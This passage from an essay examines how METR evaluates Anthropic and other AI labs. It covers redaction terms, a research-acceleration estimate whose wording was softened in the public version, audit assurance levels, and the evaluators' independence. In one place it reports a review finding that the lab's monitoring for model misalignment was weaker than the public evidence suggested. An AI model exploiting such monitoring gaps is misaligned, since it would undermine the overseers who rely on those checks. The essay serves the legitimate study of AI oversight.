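so at least 11 of the original 23 had gone. METR writes that Anthropic's published report addressed many of its earlier points. But METR was about to publish its objections, and a junior tester with the same objections would have had less influence. To find out how Anthropic treats its own staff's criticism, an evaluator would have to make the same count for the Stress-Testing Team's draft.

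### Four companies and a silent exit

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. They saw a draft of the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

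A company could leave the pilot without the public knowing it had joined, provided it had not yet approved any of its information for release. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the published report would look the same. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. That may have been good editing, but a team lead might give the same reasons for leaving an awkward finding out of a summary for an executive. Bad news also has to pass through evaluators, who can soften it like anyone else.

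### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and reportedly had access to internal chat channels. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

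The team also looked at informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, in which staff voted with emoji reactions. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Slack normally shows who chose each emoji, so such a poll would be useless for asking whether people are afraid of their managers.

Fifteen interviews can also easily miss a hidden problem. In the earlier example, where 2 percent of staff know that a score is invalid, fifteen random interviews would reveal it only 14 percent of the time. METR needed to interview people who understood the pace of research. For a study of warnings, it would have to interview the people who run and check the safety tests.

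METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

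Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued the details were commercially sensitive, Brinsa reports. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A lab might redact less from a study of culture, because competitors would gain nothing from learning, for example, that Anthropic's leaders had answered nine of 14 written objections. But the objections themselves would probably mention training methods. The evaluator and the lab could agree beforehand that the lab may redact the content of messages, but not their number, their dates or the ranks of the people involved.

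### Who controls the text

On 15 October 2026, two weeks before the eleven-week assessment ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff got company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis and that the team can use almost the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

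METR did other work that autumn on weaker terms. METR (2026) drafted its summary of what Claude Mythos 5.1 could do, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on the final text. METR (2026) published its summary for the next version on 9 November under the same terms, although it had made the observations in September. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

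| METR's work | What METR could use | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts, an internal critique, written answers, interviews | Redact its own report, with METR commenting publicly on the redactions |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave silently before approving any |
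| Summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days with the model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither |
| Eleven-week assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, about fifteen interviews, staff polls | Redact any non-public information |
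| Employee-like access, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems | Require some redactions, but not veto the risk analysis |

METR states the terms at the top of most of these documents. Anyone quoting its conclusions should check those terms, because "METR agreed that the risk was low" is stronger evidence if the company could not edit that statement.

### One estimate in two versions

METR's access has produced one clear example of a finding that became milder between versions. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News stories such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this claim.

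METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

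The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2. If an estimate is 1.97 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's own probability would have been lower, since it suspected its estimate was too high. Even so, few readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that Anthropic found it plausible that the figure was already above 2.

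In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Jurkovic and colleagues separately reviewed the section on misalignment, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

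These differences don't show that Anthropic's leaders were badly informed. The wording was softened between the private version and the public one, and anyone who approved the private version could have read the doubt about the factor of 2. An evaluator would need the earlier drafts to find out whether the private version was itself milder than what the researchers first wrote. They would also need the comments on those drafts to find out who changed the wording and why.

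### Following a finding through the drafts

An evaluator with employee-like access could make the same comparison lower in the organisation. The versions for the misconfigured cyberattack test might look like this.

| Document | Wording | New evidence since the last version |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's ticket | "The score is invalid" | The cut-off answers |
| Team lead's weekly summary | "The score may be too low" | None |
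| Briefing for the release executive | "One evaluation had a settings issue" | None |
| Published risk report | "All evaluations have limitations" | None |

The last column is needed because a finding can become milder for good reasons. First reports of a problem are often too alarming because people write them before investigating. If the team had rerun the test and got the same score, a calmer summary would have been correct.

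A single case is weak evidence, so the evaluator should take a random sample of findings and ask two people to rate how serious each version sounds, without telling them which version came first. Suppose that in 20 cases with no new evidence, the final version was milder in 12, stronger in three and unchanged in five. If edits were equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least 12 of the 15 changed findings would be milder is about 1.8 percent. The evaluator could then check which step caused most of the change. If most of it came from the team leads' summaries, the executive could ask to see the original tickets.

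The evaluator could also check what happened to internal dissent. For each written objection to a draft, there are four possible outcomes:

- the authors changed the text
- the text kept its conclusion but mentioned the disagreement
- somebody with authority replied with reasons, and the text stayed the same
- nobody replied

The third outcome can be healthy, because some objections are wrong. The evaluator should ask the objectors whether the reasons addressed their point. The fourth is the most worrying, particularly if it happens more often to junior staff. Leaders' replies also show which of Westrum's six responses they tend towards. For example, "How did this get past review?" is inquiry, and "Let's keep this in the team" is encapsulation.

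METR's own publications show that recording disagreement is feasible. In November it attributed its main conclusion to most of the team, so readers know that some members did not share it. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained in an appendix how its review had changed between them. If a lab kept similar notes on its risk reports, an evaluator could spend less time searching old messages.

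### A proposal for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors should use confidential information to check AI labs' claims about safety and security. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can mainly judge a particular system | The peak of current practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI |
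| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For the engineer's test, an auditor at the first level might learn that the lab has a procedure for checking test settings. An auditor at the second level could interview the engineer and read the minutes of the release decision. Only an auditor at the fourth level could be sure that the lab had not hidden the ticket.

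Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and read governance records, including evidence of how leaders made decisions. They say safety culture changes slowly and needs a thorough assessment from time to time, while software can continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's settings. Theirs is one of the few proposals for AI labs that explicitly use Westrum's scale from pathological to generative cultures.

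Two auditors might place the same lab differently on that scale after the same interviews. They would probably agree more often if they first classified the lab's response to each warning, as in the comparison of drafts, and then based the overall label on those classifications.

The proposal also has safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop around for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between an AI company and an auditing job. Three of the listed authors work at METR, which would have to meet these standards if it became an auditor.

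### The case against METR as a check

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing access. He cited as a precedent bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The comparison is reasonable for the work itself, since both jobs involve reading internal records and questioning people who know the business better than the visitor does.

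In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic announced the detailed terms a month after the essay appeared, but they don't fully resolve any of the three objections.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

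METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models. These rules deal mainly with money, whereas Gyges raises a concern about friendship. In Dibble's study of students, fear of distressing a friend was the best predictor of reluctance to share bad news, so an evaluator may hesitate to embarrass friends at a lab even if no money is involved. But staff may also tell a friend things they would never tell a stranger from a government office. A lab could get some of this candor and some independence by pairing METR with an evaluator who has no friends there.

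METR doesn't have enough technical staff to put six people in each of five labs. That would take 30, and its website lists 27. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But new staff would need expertise in organisations as well as AI, because reading a model's benchmark scores does little to prepare someone to work out why a team has stopped filing objections.

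Gyges's most serious objection is that access can be revoked, and here the comparison with banks fails. A bank supervisor's powers come from the law, so a bank that dislikes the findings can't remove the supervisor. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and can withdraw it. Doing so would be embarrassing, because Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but METR would still have to leave. Even a legal mandate might not secure deep access, as the Boeing review showed.

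Measurements can be biased because evaluators who want to keep their access may avoid findings that could end it, even if nobody at the lab asks them to. So far, METR has published several unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic. In May 2026, for example, METR wrote that it did not think the February report on automated research adequately supported its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. This is evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism of its arguments, but weaker evidence about how it would react to a finding that a named executive had ignored a warning.

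Readers could better judge an evaluator's independence if they could see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing it would show which evaluators are competent and "hard-hitting", and would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. By this standard, the November assessment gives readers too little evidence to judge METR's independence. They know that METR reached a conclusion Anthropic might have disliked, but can't tell whether the redacted evidence supported a stronger one.

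### Do people write differently when outsiders can read it?

An engineer who knows that METR can read internal messages might raise a problem by phone instead, or describe it more cautiously. The written record would then contain fewer warnings even if staff raised as many as before. A manager who knows that evaluators compare drafts could also make the first draft mild, so that later drafts don't look softer. The evaluator should therefore start from the test result or the original ticket, which people create before they think about the risk report.

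An evaluator's presence may instead lead staff to put more in writing, because a written warning is harder to ignore when an outsider may ask about it. Managers may also try harder to find problems before the evaluator does. Anthropic discovered its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

Evaluators can get some idea of how their access affects what staff write by comparing messages from before and after it began. Suppose staff wrote 30 objections in the three months before the evaluators arrived and 18 in the three months after. If nothing had changed, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. But the fall could mean staff had moved their objections to phone calls or had found fewer problems.

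A second count, like the chart reviews in hospitals, would help to separate the two explanations. If reviewers searched the test transcripts from both periods and found that staff had written up 60 percent of the problems before the evaluators arrived and 30 percent afterwards, staff had probably become more guarded. If the share stayed at 60 percent, there were probably fewer problems to write up.

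Old messages are the best protection against observer effects, because employees wrote them expecting only colleagues to read them. An evaluator who arrived in October could still read how a team had discussed a faulty test in April. The lab would need to suspend any automatic deletion before announcing the evaluator's arrival.

Staff would also need to know what the evaluator will tell their managers. A promise not to name anyone may not be enough if the lab's security software records which messages the evaluator opens. A manager who saw that the evaluator had opened an engineer's ticket and then booked an interview with that engineer could easily guess why. The evaluator could avoid this by copying whole channels and interviewing every member of a team.
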